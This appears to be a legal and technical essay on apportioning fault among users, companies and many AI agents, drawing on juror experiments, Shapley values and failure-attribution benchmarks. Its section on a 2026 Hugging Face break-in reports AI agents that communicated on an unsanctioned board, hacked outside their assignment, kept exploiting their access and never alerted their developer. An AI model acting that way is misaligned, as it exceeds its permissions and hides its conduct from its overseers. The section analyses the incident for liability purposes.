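Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame machines less than humans. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less. Matija Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) found that people blamed a robot more than a human for declining to sacrifice one person for the good of many. In a 2025 study set in mental health care, people judged humans and machines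 about equally.

Researchers disagree about the results of an experiment by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021), which compared a robot, a human and a corporation that made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado report that the robot got less blame than the others, while *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the blame as relatively similar for all three.

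The findings may conflict partly because studies compare the AI with different humans. In the bank story, the AI that chose to hack was rated 79.5, higher than the human in the same story (50.9) but lower than a human who did the same thing (92.7). Depending on the comparison, a researcher could truthfully report that people hold machines more responsible than humans or less responsible.

People can also divide payment differently from blame. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2023) asked who should pay when a machine causes harm. Their respondents named both developers and users but expected developers to pay more.

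### Where the AI's share goes

People who rate each party's blame from 0 to 100 don't have to choose between the parties, as jurors reaching a verdict do. In a study published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault. They first taught the participants that an act counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

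Each participant judged two of four cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that built and deployed it.

- Data loss: a restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.
- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book.
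- Weight-loss plan: a man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet, which was safe, and a friend's advice to fast, which was not.
- Fake kidnapping: a fan makes fake recordings of a woman's voice with an AI and with other software, and a scammer plays one of them to her husband.

At first the participants could assign fault to the AI itself, and 36% of them did so in at least one case. The AI received some fault in 25% of all verdicts. This share was about 40% for the manuscript and 37% for the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet, where nothing showed that the AI had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company allowed it to.

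Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to assign fault to the AI in these cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. Three participants had started with identical figures for the manuscript, and each moved the AI's 15% differently:

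| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased the other three shares in proportion. Participant C increased the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the company's.

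How often blame "leaks", as the researchers call it, depends on which of the first two answers counts as normal. If the company ought to absorb the AI's share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If scaling up is normal, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The second count leaves out two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, since there was nothing to scale.)

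The 73% figure therefore depends on a view about who should answer for an AI. A court that treated the AI like an employee would share that view, because the Restatement adds an employee's whole share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's own 45%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The 27% figure is harder to dismiss, because those participants divided the fault among the humans and the company differently when only the AI's legal status changed.

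If each defendant pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the novelist would collect $30,000 from the company under participant C's division of blame and $55,000 under participant A's.

### Do jurors bend the numbers to get a result?

In the last stage of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts as they typed. One-third learned rules without a threshold. The rest learned a rule with one, such as a bar on recovery for a victim who is 50% at fault, or full liability for a defendant who is 51% at fault.

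The thresholds rarely changed a verdict. Of the 258 verdicts given under a threshold rule, 10 crossed the threshold, 9 of them in the victim's favor. Of the 131 verdicts given without one, 3 crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. When the researchers pooled them, a threshold raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

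The few people who crossed a threshold tended to give a new reason based on the facts. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story did not mention. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% but repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

Real verdicts suggest a much stronger effect. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 American jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005, which were not selected for any connection with AI. Juries put more than half the fault on the victim in 21.9% of cases in states with pure comparative fault, compared with 7.6% in states with a 51% bar.

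The law could also produce this gap without any bending by jurors, because victims who expect to be barred may settle or never sue. Best and Donohue reply that missing cases would not explain why juries in states with a bar found victims 40% to 50% at fault more often. That reply is too quick, because the figures are percentages of all verdicts, so removing some cases raises the percentages for the rest. The last column of this table shows what would happen to the verdicts in the pure states if enough cases above 50% disappeared to match the other states:

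| Victim's share of fault | Pure states | States with a 51% bar | Pure states with cases above 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40% to 49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| Above 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Missing cases alone would have raised the share of verdicts in the 40% to 49% range to only 14.3%, but it was 19.5%. The extra verdicts fall just below the bar, as one would expect if jurors were helping victims avoid it.

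Knowing about the 51% bar also affected how mock jurors assigned fault in an older experiment, *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998). In it, 489 students watched a four-hour reconstruction of a real trial over a crash in which a delivery truck hit a young driver and left her with permanent brain damage, then deliberated in 84 panels. Panels that knew about the bar put 44.0% of the fault on the defendants, against 34.4% for panels that did not. The informed panels also made smaller awards when they found for the injured driver, so the average payment hardly differed. In an exit survey, 37.6% of the informed jurors agreed that knowing about the bar had led them to assign the defendants more fault.

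Nguyen and colleagues' design probably explains much of the difference. Their participants had already divided the fault twice before they heard about the threshold, and they could see their previous answers on the screen. Leibman and colleagues told their panels about the threshold before they deliberated. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' participants also started far from a threshold. Of the 34 who judged the data loss under a 50% threshold, only 12 had initially put the victim's share of the fault between 50% and 70%.

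Nguyen and colleagues use this result to support a change in the law that would make companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable when their unintentional acts together cause a harm that cannot be divided. The novelist could then collect $75,000 from the company under participant C's division, even if the editor had no money. The remaining $25,000 would still be lost, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule does not help when the AI's share moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

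One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for an innocent company so that the victim could collect everything from it. Nguyen and colleagues think the experiment makes this unlikely. Participants who learned about joint and several liability had earlier put no fault on the company in 58 verdicts, and they changed only 2 of those to give it some. Their training described a user with no money and a company that could pay, but they were not told whether the user in either of their own cases could pay, which may have weakened the main motive for inventing fault.

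If jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the wrong party because they do not know who is legally responsible for the AI, a simpler remedy would be for a judge to tell them.

### Which method the judgements resemble

Of the three methods, these judgements are closest to a jury's percentages of fault. In both stories, the loss at the bank required a request from Henry and a hack. The NESS test therefore counts both as causes, and an equal-weight Shapley value that includes his request gives him half. But participants rated Henry 31 points higher when he ordered the hacking than when he asked for money. The difference was his intention, which jurors should consider under section 8 of the Restatement. A Shapley value that counted only wrongful acts would distinguish the two stories, but it would give Henry nothing for the innocent request, whereas participants rated him at 50.9.

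The participants' causal ratings did not simply follow the but-for test. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When Henry ordered the hacking, they thought the losses about equally unlikely without him and without the AI (24 and 22 out of 100) but rated him 20 points higher as a cause. When the story included a developer who had known the risk, they put the likelihood of the losses without Henry at 59 but still rated him 86 as a cause.

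Splitting the AI into two components lowers Henry's share under the Shapley value from a half to a third, if each component counts as a contributor. Adding a careless developer would lower it in the same way, if proper tests would have prevented the hack. But the formula would lower the AI's share as much as Henry's, whereas in the experiment only Henry's rating fell.

The mock jurors also seem to have decided causation before comparing fault, much as courts do. Among those who judged both the kidnapping and the diet, 88% of the verdicts put no fault on the company, which neither story linked to the harm. This is partly because Nguyen and colleagues had taught them that fault requires causation.

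People can apparently say who was more at fault far more reliably than they can say by how much, and a court needs to know how much to divide $84,000. Each participant had answered questions about whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When these answers made one party look worse than another, that party got at least as large a share of the fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the same shares had been assigned to the parties at random. When the answers were identical for two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

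None of these stories clearly involves a harm that had more causes than were needed to produce it, which is the kind of case where the methods disagree most. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people would blame the clerk more or less when a second checking agent makes the same mistake.

### From what people think to what courts should do

Surveys can show that people rate a human as more responsible than an AI for the same act, but not whether they are right to. They might be correctly recognising that a person can refuse an order, or they might just be used to blaming people. Some patterns in the ratings are clearly bad guides to responsibility. Describing the software in more detail did not halve Henry's actual responsibility, and a court that followed the ratings would favour any user whose lawyer gave a more detailed description.

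Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants held the developer responsible even for an AI that acted on its own initiative. But the developer in their story had skipped tests that could have predicted the failure, while Matthias's argument concerned failures that no maker could have predicted. People may also blame a maker without good reason.

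The participants also differed from real jurors. Those in the study by Nguyen and colleagues all had university degrees, read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers.

Even good evidence about real juries does not settle what the law should be. Best and Donohue and the legal scholar Lars Noah, whom they quote, all accept that jurors adjust their findings to avoid the 51% bar, but they disagree about whether jurors or legislators should have the last word. Best and Donohue think juries do this because the bar is unfair, and that states should abandon it. Noah thinks such juries show "a lack of respect" for a compromise that elected legislators made, and wants judges to control them more closely.

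## What happens to the shares when many agents are involved?

The clerk has so far worked with one or two agents, but many AI products use far more. In a multi-agent system, one agent takes a person's request, breaks it into subtasks and hands them to specialised agents, often from different companies (Srinivasan, 2026). When such a system does harm, everyone involved tends to count as a cause under the NESS test, and the Shapley shares depend on how one counts the agents.

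### Twenty-one suppliers

Courts have faced the problem of large numbers in asbestos cases. Ferey and Dehez quote an example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 100 units of exposure are enough to cause lung cancer and a worker receives 105, 5 from each of 21 suppliers. No supplier passes the but-for test, because the other 20 together supplied the 100 units needed. Each one does pass the NESS test, because any 20 suppliers form a minimal sufficient set and every supplier belongs to at least one such set.

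The $1,050,000 award is easy to divide here because the suppliers are alike. Each has a Shapley share of $50,000, and a jury that thought them equally careless would reach the same figure. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code, also presume equal shares when no single activity caused the whole harm or any identifiable part of it.

Green also raises the case of a supplier who adds a trivial amount, such as a tenth of a unit. Nineteen large suppliers and this one reach only 95.1 units, and 20 large ones need no help, so the small supplier belongs to no minimal sufficient set and has a Shapley share of zero. But 50 such suppliers could together replace one large supplier, and each would then be a cause with a small share. Many American states avoid these puzzles by requiring frequent and regular exposure, near the worker, before a supplier counts as a cause. A court dealing with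 hundreds of AI agents that each did very little might want a similar minimum.

### Copies and components

Suppose one software company runs n agents at the payments firm. A wrong transfer goes out if the clerk approves it and at least m of the n agents clear it. The clerk approves it, all n agents clear it, and the client loses $84,000.

In a random order of arrival, the clerk adds the whole loss if at least m agents have already arrived. The clerk is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions, so the number of agents ahead of the clerk is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n. Of those n + 1 possibilities, n − m + 1 are large enough. The clerk's share is therefore

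(n − m + 1) / (n + 1)

If the agents are copies and any one of them can clear the transfer, m is 1 and the clerk bears n/(n + 1). If they are components that must all make the mistake, m equals n and the clerk bears 1/(n + 1). In a variant where the clerk and every copy can each release the money alone, the loss is assigned to whoever arrives first, so the clerk again bears 1/(n + 1).

| What the loss required | Clerk's side pays with one agent | With two | With six |
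|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk and any one copy | $42,000 | $56,000 | $72,000 |
| The clerk and every component | $42,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 |
| The clerk or any one copy | $42,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 |

The clerk did the same thing in every column. Some of the variation reflects real differences, because an interchangeable copy matters less than an indispensable part. But engineers can describe the same program as one agent or as six components, and that choice moves $30,000 from one side to the other.

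Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same effect in markets that use Shapley values to pay people for training data. Suppose two sellers' data is worthless to a buyer unless combined, so each seller receives half the price. If one seller registers under k names, each holding an indispensable piece, that seller's share of the price rises to k/(k + 1). Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the registered names and make such splitting unprofitable.

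Copying can also increase a player's share. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when each addition is worth less the more others have already contributed, a player who creates a copy never lowers its total share and may raise it. The last row of the table is an example.

The incentives reverse when the shares determine liability, because each party then wants a smaller share. The software company would want a court to count its software as one program if every part was necessary for the harm, but as many interchangeable copies if the clerk was indispensable.

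Changing the formula does not help much. The raw Banzhaf index measures how often a contributor determines whether the harm occurs when every coalition of the others is equally likely. With six necessary components, the company's total would fall from 1/2 to 6/64, and most of the loss would be assigned to nobody. Rescaling the shares so that they add up to the whole loss gives each of the seven contributors 1/7, which is the same as the Shapley result.

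### One group for each owner

A better remedy is to group the agents before dividing anything. The game theorist Guillermo Owen (not the judge in the Wisconsin fire case) proposed a rule for this in 1977, now called the Owen value. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains it as two steps:

1. Treat each group as a single contributor and work out the groups' Shapley values.
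2. Divide each group's amount among its members, again by the Shapley method.

The result is the same as averaging over only those orders in which no outsider arrives between members of the same group.

Under this rule, a group's total always equals its Shapley value in the game between groups. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) traces this result to a 1992 article by Eyal Winter. So if all the agents belong to the software company, the company and the clerk's side each owe $42,000 in every cell of the table. With six agents, each agent's share of the company's bill is $7,000.

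The drawback of the Owen value is its weaker form of symmetry, which guarantees equal treatment only between groups and within each group. Six necessary components and the clerk all make the same contributions to every coalition, yet the clerk's share is six times as large as a component's. This drawback seems minor in a dispute about money, because components don't pay damages.

Even with grouping, the result depends on the number of owners. If the six necessary components came from six unrelated companies, the clerk's side would be back to $12,000. That is defensible if each company made its own mistake, but much less so if one parent company has put each component in a separate subsidiary. Burnat and Davidson point out that software can detect copies by their resemblance, but that this doesn't work when an owner divides its holdings into quite different pieces. Finding the owner then takes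 other evidence, such as linked accounts or checked identities.

### Who belongs together?

Ownership is only one way to group agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on other companies' models, and works with the home's voice assistant and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. The original assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

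Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identification separates agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each one incentives. Dividing the cost of harm between people and companies requires only thin identification.

Even so, an action can be traced to more than one company. Suppose the payments firm buys six checking agents from six vendors, any one of which can clear a transfer, and all six run on a model from the same developer. Grouping by vendor gives six groups besides the clerk's, and the clerk's side pays $72,000. Grouping by model gives one group besides the clerk's, and the clerk's side pays $42,000. I would choose the grouping based on where the mistake came from. If the model misread account numbers and the vendors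 had no reason to know, there was one wrong, and the developer is responsible for it. If each vendor carelessly switched off a check that the model performed well, there were six wrongs, one by each vendor.

For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its acts would carry a digital certificate. An AI system managing an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents pursuing the same goals, because sharing it with the wrong agents could make the A-corp lose its assets.

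The certificate suits contracts and payments better than accidents or break-ins, because an agent can do damage without presenting a certificate. The scheme could also bring back the problem of splitting, because an owner could change its share by creating more A-corps if courts treated each one as a separate party.

### Too many coalitions to examine

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires knowing the potential damage of every coalition. A group of n contributors has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, not counting the empty one, so two contributors have 3, seven have 127, and Green's 21 suppliers have 2,097,151. For 700 agents, the number has 211 digits.

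This is easy when the contributors are identical, because only their number matters, as in the clerk's formula. Otherwise the usual method is sampling, which means averaging what the contributor adds across random orders of arrival. If the harm is all or nothing, 10,000 random orders will usually put a share within one percentage point of its true value ($840 out of $84,000), however many contributors there are.

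An error of one percentage point is too large to be useful when shares are very small. If 700 agents each have a share of about 0.14%, that error is seven times the share. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the share would take about 70,000 orders.

Sampling also doesn't make each judgement any easier. For every order drawn, someone must decide whether, for example, a particular 312 agents would have caused the harm if the other 388 had behaved properly. Grouping the agents by owner helps more, since one firm and one software company form only 3 coalitions.

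### Blamed more for doing better

A further difficulty arises when agents adapt to one another. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues, considers agents that act repeatedly in a shared environment, and measures each group's blame by how much better the result would have been if that group had acted as well as possible while the others carried on as before. The Shapley value then lacks two properties that one might want:

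- Performance monotonicity: an agent that switches to conduct with an equal or better result, while the others' conduct stays fixed, never gets more blame for it.
- Rationality: no agent or group gets more blame than the amount by which it could have improved the result by itself.

An example shows both failures. One agent reads invoices and makes errors that cost an average of $30 per invoice. A checking agent can have staff phone every payee, which prevents every error but costs $20 per invoice. If the first agent read every invoice correctly and staff made no calls, the cost would be zero.

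| What the checker does | Average cost per invoice | Reader's Shapley blame | Checker's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders no calls | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| Orders a call for every invoice | $20 | $10 | $10 |

In the first row, the checker could save $10 if it changed first and nothing if the reader had already become perfect, so its share of the blame is the average, $5. In the second row, neither agent could save anything by changing alone. The calls would still cost $20 if the reader were perfect, and stopping them while the reader was still imperfect would cost more. Both agents would have to change to save the $20, so each gets half the blame. The checker reduced the total cost by $10, but its own blame doubled from $5 to $10.

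No adjustment will remove the problem completely. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with three of Shapley's axioms (efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom). The invoice example shows why if the reader's errors cost only $20 when nobody telephones. The checker's two options then have equal results, so its blame must be the same under both. If it orders no calls, no change it could make would ever save money, so its blame must be zero. But if it orders calls, the two agents are in identical positions and must split the $20, so its blame must be $10, which contradicts the requirement that its blame be the same under both options.

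In the team's simulation, two agents steered together, and one could override the other by accepting a penalty. The overriding agent would have acted best by judging its partner's reliability correctly, but doing so did not give it the lowest Shapley blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose "average participation" instead. For each possible group, it splits the amount the group could have saved equally among the members who matter, then averages over all the groups. In the first version of the invoice example, ordering the calls lowers the checker's blame from $8.33 to $3.33, as it should. But the two agents' blame then adds up to only $6.67 of the $20 cost. That may be acceptable for evaluating software, but a court that used the rule would leave the victim with two-thirds of the loss.

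Courts largely avoid the paradox because they ask whether each party took reasonable care. A checker that orders calls because its partner is unreliable has taken reasonable care, so its owner is not at fault, and the reader's company owes the full $20. The paradox is a serious problem for engineers who use Shapley values to train agents or to decide which one to replace.

### Sharing a loss weakens the reason to prevent it

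In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams that produce a joint result when nobody can observe each member's effort. He proved that if the members' shares always add up to exactly that result, no way of setting them gives every member the right incentive.

A member bears the full burden of its extra effort but receives only a share of what that effort produces. To have the right incentive, each member would have to receive all of any gain it created, but several members cannot each receive all of the same gain.

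Splitting losses equally among many companies can leave each with too little reason to prevent them. Suppose seven companies each supply an untested component to a payment system. Each component causes $12,000 a year in losses, but nobody can tell which component caused which error. Testing a component costs $5,000 and would prevent its $12,000 in losses. If the companies split the losses equally, a company that tests reduces its own share by only $1,714, so none of them tests. Together they lose $84,000, when testing every component would have cost $35,000.

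Holmström proposed dropping the requirement that the shares add up to the total, for instance by making every member pay a penalty to an outsider when the result falls short. Charging each of the seven companies for the whole loss would make each one test, but it would collect seven times what the victims lost.

This fits with Lando and Schweizer's finding that any division among negligent parties gives good incentives, because their proof assumes that a court can see who was careless. If the other six companies have tested, the one that has not would owe its $12,000 alone, so spending $5,000 becomes worthwhile. With many agents, courts' ability to tell careful companies from careless ones therefore matters more than choosing the ideal formula for dividing the loss.

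### When no component was faulty

In the hardest cases, no company was careless. Suppose an invoice for $840 shows the amount in the European style, as "840,00". One company's agent reads the invoice and copies the amount exactly, as documented. Another company's agent makes the payment, treating commas as thousands separators and dropping them, also as documented. A third company's coordinating agent chose both of them that morning. The customer pays $84,000, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra $83,160.

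The NESS test counts all three agents' acts as causes. But if nobody was careless, a jury would have to divide 100% of the fault among parties that had none. The Shapley value can't divide the loss either, because the potential damage it divides counts only wrongful acts. Counting participation instead of wrongdoing would give each agent a third, but the supplier who printed the invoice and the client who hired the firm were equally necessary, and counting them too would make the client bear a fifth of its own loss.

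A court should examine how the agents were combined before accepting that nobody was at fault. Somebody decided to let agents that had never worked together move $84,000 without a spending limit or a test on a small sum. That decision may well have been careless even though each agent worked as described.

If nobody was careless in that way either, existing law offers little help. Srinivasan explains that the American rules on component parts assume somebody chose a product's parts in advance, while here one agent chose the others as it ran. Employer-style liability requires someone who authorised the agent's acts, but no human picked this combination of agents. California's ban on blaming the AI does not specify which of the three companies it binds.

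Several rules could fill the gap:

- Firm-level liability would make the deployer pay for whatever its system did. The client can easily identify the payments firm, and the firm can negotiate with its suppliers. But it may be small, and it may not know which agents its software called.
- Joint enterprise is a doctrine that makes people with a common purpose and shared control answer for one another's negligence. It fits badly, because the three companies never agreed to act together and there is no negligence to pass on.
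- Strict liability would remove the need for fault, though strict liability for products still requires a defect. A court could call the assembled system defective, but it would then have to decide who had assembled it.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Proportional fault cannot divide liability when no one is at fault. The presumption looks the most practical to me because it identifies one payer without percentages, and because that developer can limit which agents its product may call. The developer could rebut it by showing, for instance, that the firm had switched those limits off.

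### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others. Together they reached goals they could not have reached alone.

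The agents involved in the harm were not individually blameless. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but most carried on. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it. The agents' conduct also varied. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had.

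Assessing the agents one by one would achieve very little. Most of the 700 were probably replaceable, so few would pass the but-for test. The NESS test, however, could count nearly all of them as causes. The other 500 or so are harder to classify because some may have shared information that the attackers used.

Even the most prominent agent may not have been necessary. METR estimates that during its active periods, this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to it. But agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, so another coordinator might have emerged. A Shapley value for this agent would depend mostly on a guess about whether one would have.

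We could also infer almost nothing about OpenAI's share from the shares of individual agents. Suppose its failure to keep the agents apart counts as one contributor alongside 700 identical agents. By the clerk's formula, that failure's share of the harm is 601/701, or about 86%, if any 100 agents would have been enough, and 1/701, or about 0.14%, if all 700 were needed.

How the shares divide among the agents doesn't affect who pays, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and gave them their tasks. The 1,200 agents count as one party when grouped by owner, so a dispute over shares remains only if someone outside OpenAI was also at fault.

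California's lawsuit takes the same approach. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (as quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta blames the company's security practices and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". These allegations concern what the company did before the agents met, so the state does not have to show which agent did what.

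*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. This reply could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, although American courts treat normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. It also weakens any argument that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since a problem every lab knows about is foreseeable. The court has not yet decided any of this.

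The division would be much harder if the agents had belonged to different companies. Suppose 700 equally active agents carried out a break-in, 600 from one company and 100 from another. Counted individually, the smaller company's agents bear one-seventh of the harm, however many agents the break-in needed. If the agents are grouped by company, the shares depend on how many were needed. If 500 would have been enough, the larger company's agents could have managed alone, and the smaller company's share is zero. If 650 were needed, both companies were necessary, and each bears half. A court could restore the one-seventh share in the second case by weighting the companies 6 to 1, but no weights can change the first, because a company whose agents never make the difference has a share of zero whatever its weight.

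## Can the facts these methods need be established?

In the example of 700 agents from two companies, the smaller company was responsible for none of the harm if 500 agents would have been enough for the break-in, and for half of it if 650 were needed. Nobody can tell from a record of the event how many were needed, because that depends on what would have happened with fewer agents. The but-for test, the NESS test, fault percentages and the Shapley value all depend on facts of this kind, but some need many more than others.

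### What each method needs

| Method | Hypothetical scenarios with two, three and seven parties | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 2, 3, 7 | Nothing |
| NESS test | Enough to find a sufficient set for each cause | A causal model, and evidence of which process ran to completion |
| Fault percentages | Those of whichever causal test the court uses | A standard of care, and how far each party fell short of it |
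| Shapley value | 2, 6, 126 | The size of the loss in each scenario |

With two parties, the Shapley value needs the same scenarios as the but-for test, since removing either the clerk's haste or the wrong draft leaves only the other. With three parties, the but-for test covers only the three pairs, while the Shapley value also requires knowing what each party would have caused alone. The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new party.

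The Shapley value also needs more precise answers. A civil court applying the but-for test to the clerk's approval asks only whether a careful clerk would probably have caught the wrong account number, so its finding is the same whether careful clerks never miss such errors or miss them 40% of the time. Under the Shapley value, each percentage point added to that miss rate moves $420 of the $84,000 from the firm to the software company.

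The NESS test requires a causal model, an account of which conditions together produce a result and by what steps. Such a model exists for bank transfers, but nobody has one that predicts which invoices a language model will misread. The test is therefore much better at identifying what caused the events after the wrong draft than what caused the draft itself.

Comparative fault also requires a standard of care, which evidence about causes cannot supply. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for auditing groups of AI agents. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

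### What a log can settle

A good log shows what happened, often better than witnesses could. It can show which of two orders reached the bank first, whether the agent compared the account number with the one on file, and what the clerk's screen displayed. These facts are most of what a court needs to recognise preemption.

However, the other side may dispute the log. Du and Chen point out that developers built these records for debugging, and that the records don't establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing. In Audita, every agent signs each message and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and a recorder seals them all into a file that nobody can later change without detection. A forged entry fails the check. A deleted entry leaves a visible gap, which makes the culprit's responsibility less certain but never fully clears the culprit.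 All this assumes that the agents influence one another only through recorded messages, so the log would not show, for example, a supervisor telling the clerk in the corridor to hurry up.

Even a complete and accurate log describes only the run that took place. Many researchers have still tried to infer causes from logs, usually by asking a language model, called a judge, to find where things went wrong in the transcript.

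### Reading the cause off the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each failure is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Those transcripts recorded what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a record. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with the inputs included. With full records, their best transcript-reading method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system's description, the figures fell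 to 54% and 17%. Letting the method re-run the system to check its guesses raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

In these tests the judge knew the correct answer to the task, as a court usually would. Without that answer, accuracy on full records fell to 59.1% in identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% in identifying the step.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, produced 12,326 failures with a known faulty step without relying on human labels. They replayed successful runs exactly up to some point, inserted an error there and let the runs continue until they failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three general-purpose models on 311 of these failures and found that they named the right step 56% to 59% of the time.

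That progress may be overstated, because Xu and Gao also found that inserting errors leaves traces. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found the error in all 311 runs. Another collection, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A similar program was right on 65.7% of its inserted errors but only 20% of its natural ones, while the best general-purpose models reached 54.5% on the natural ones. Real accidents involve natural errors, so the results on those are the better guide.

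Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested how well judges can find where an agent went wrong. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted the agent from many points in each, about 331 times per run, to measure how its chance of success changed from step to step. Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, then marked the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success had not fallen at 66% of the steps they marked, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. The newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

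The 7 out of 188 figure is a little unfair to the judges because the restarts could not reliably locate that step either. In simulated repeats, the restart procedure picked the same step only 28% of the time. The 66% figure is more damaging because it does not depend on finding one best step.

### Running the agent again

An AI agent, unlike a driver or a clerk, can repeat a decision from the same starting point. The procedure has five steps:

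1. Record the run, including everything the agent read, each action it took and each reply from its tools.
2. Restore the agent and its surroundings to the moment just before the step in question.
3. Let the agent decide that step again, or put a corrected action in its place, and let it carry on to the end.
4. Repeat this many times, because the agent's choices vary, and count how often the harm follows.
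5. Do the same with the original action left in place, and compare the two rates.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could repair 62 failed runs by changing one action. As a control, the study replayed the agent's own action at a random step, changing nothing, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without that control, more than a quarter of corrections that changed nothing would have seemed to work. The best model's corrections raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the control. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

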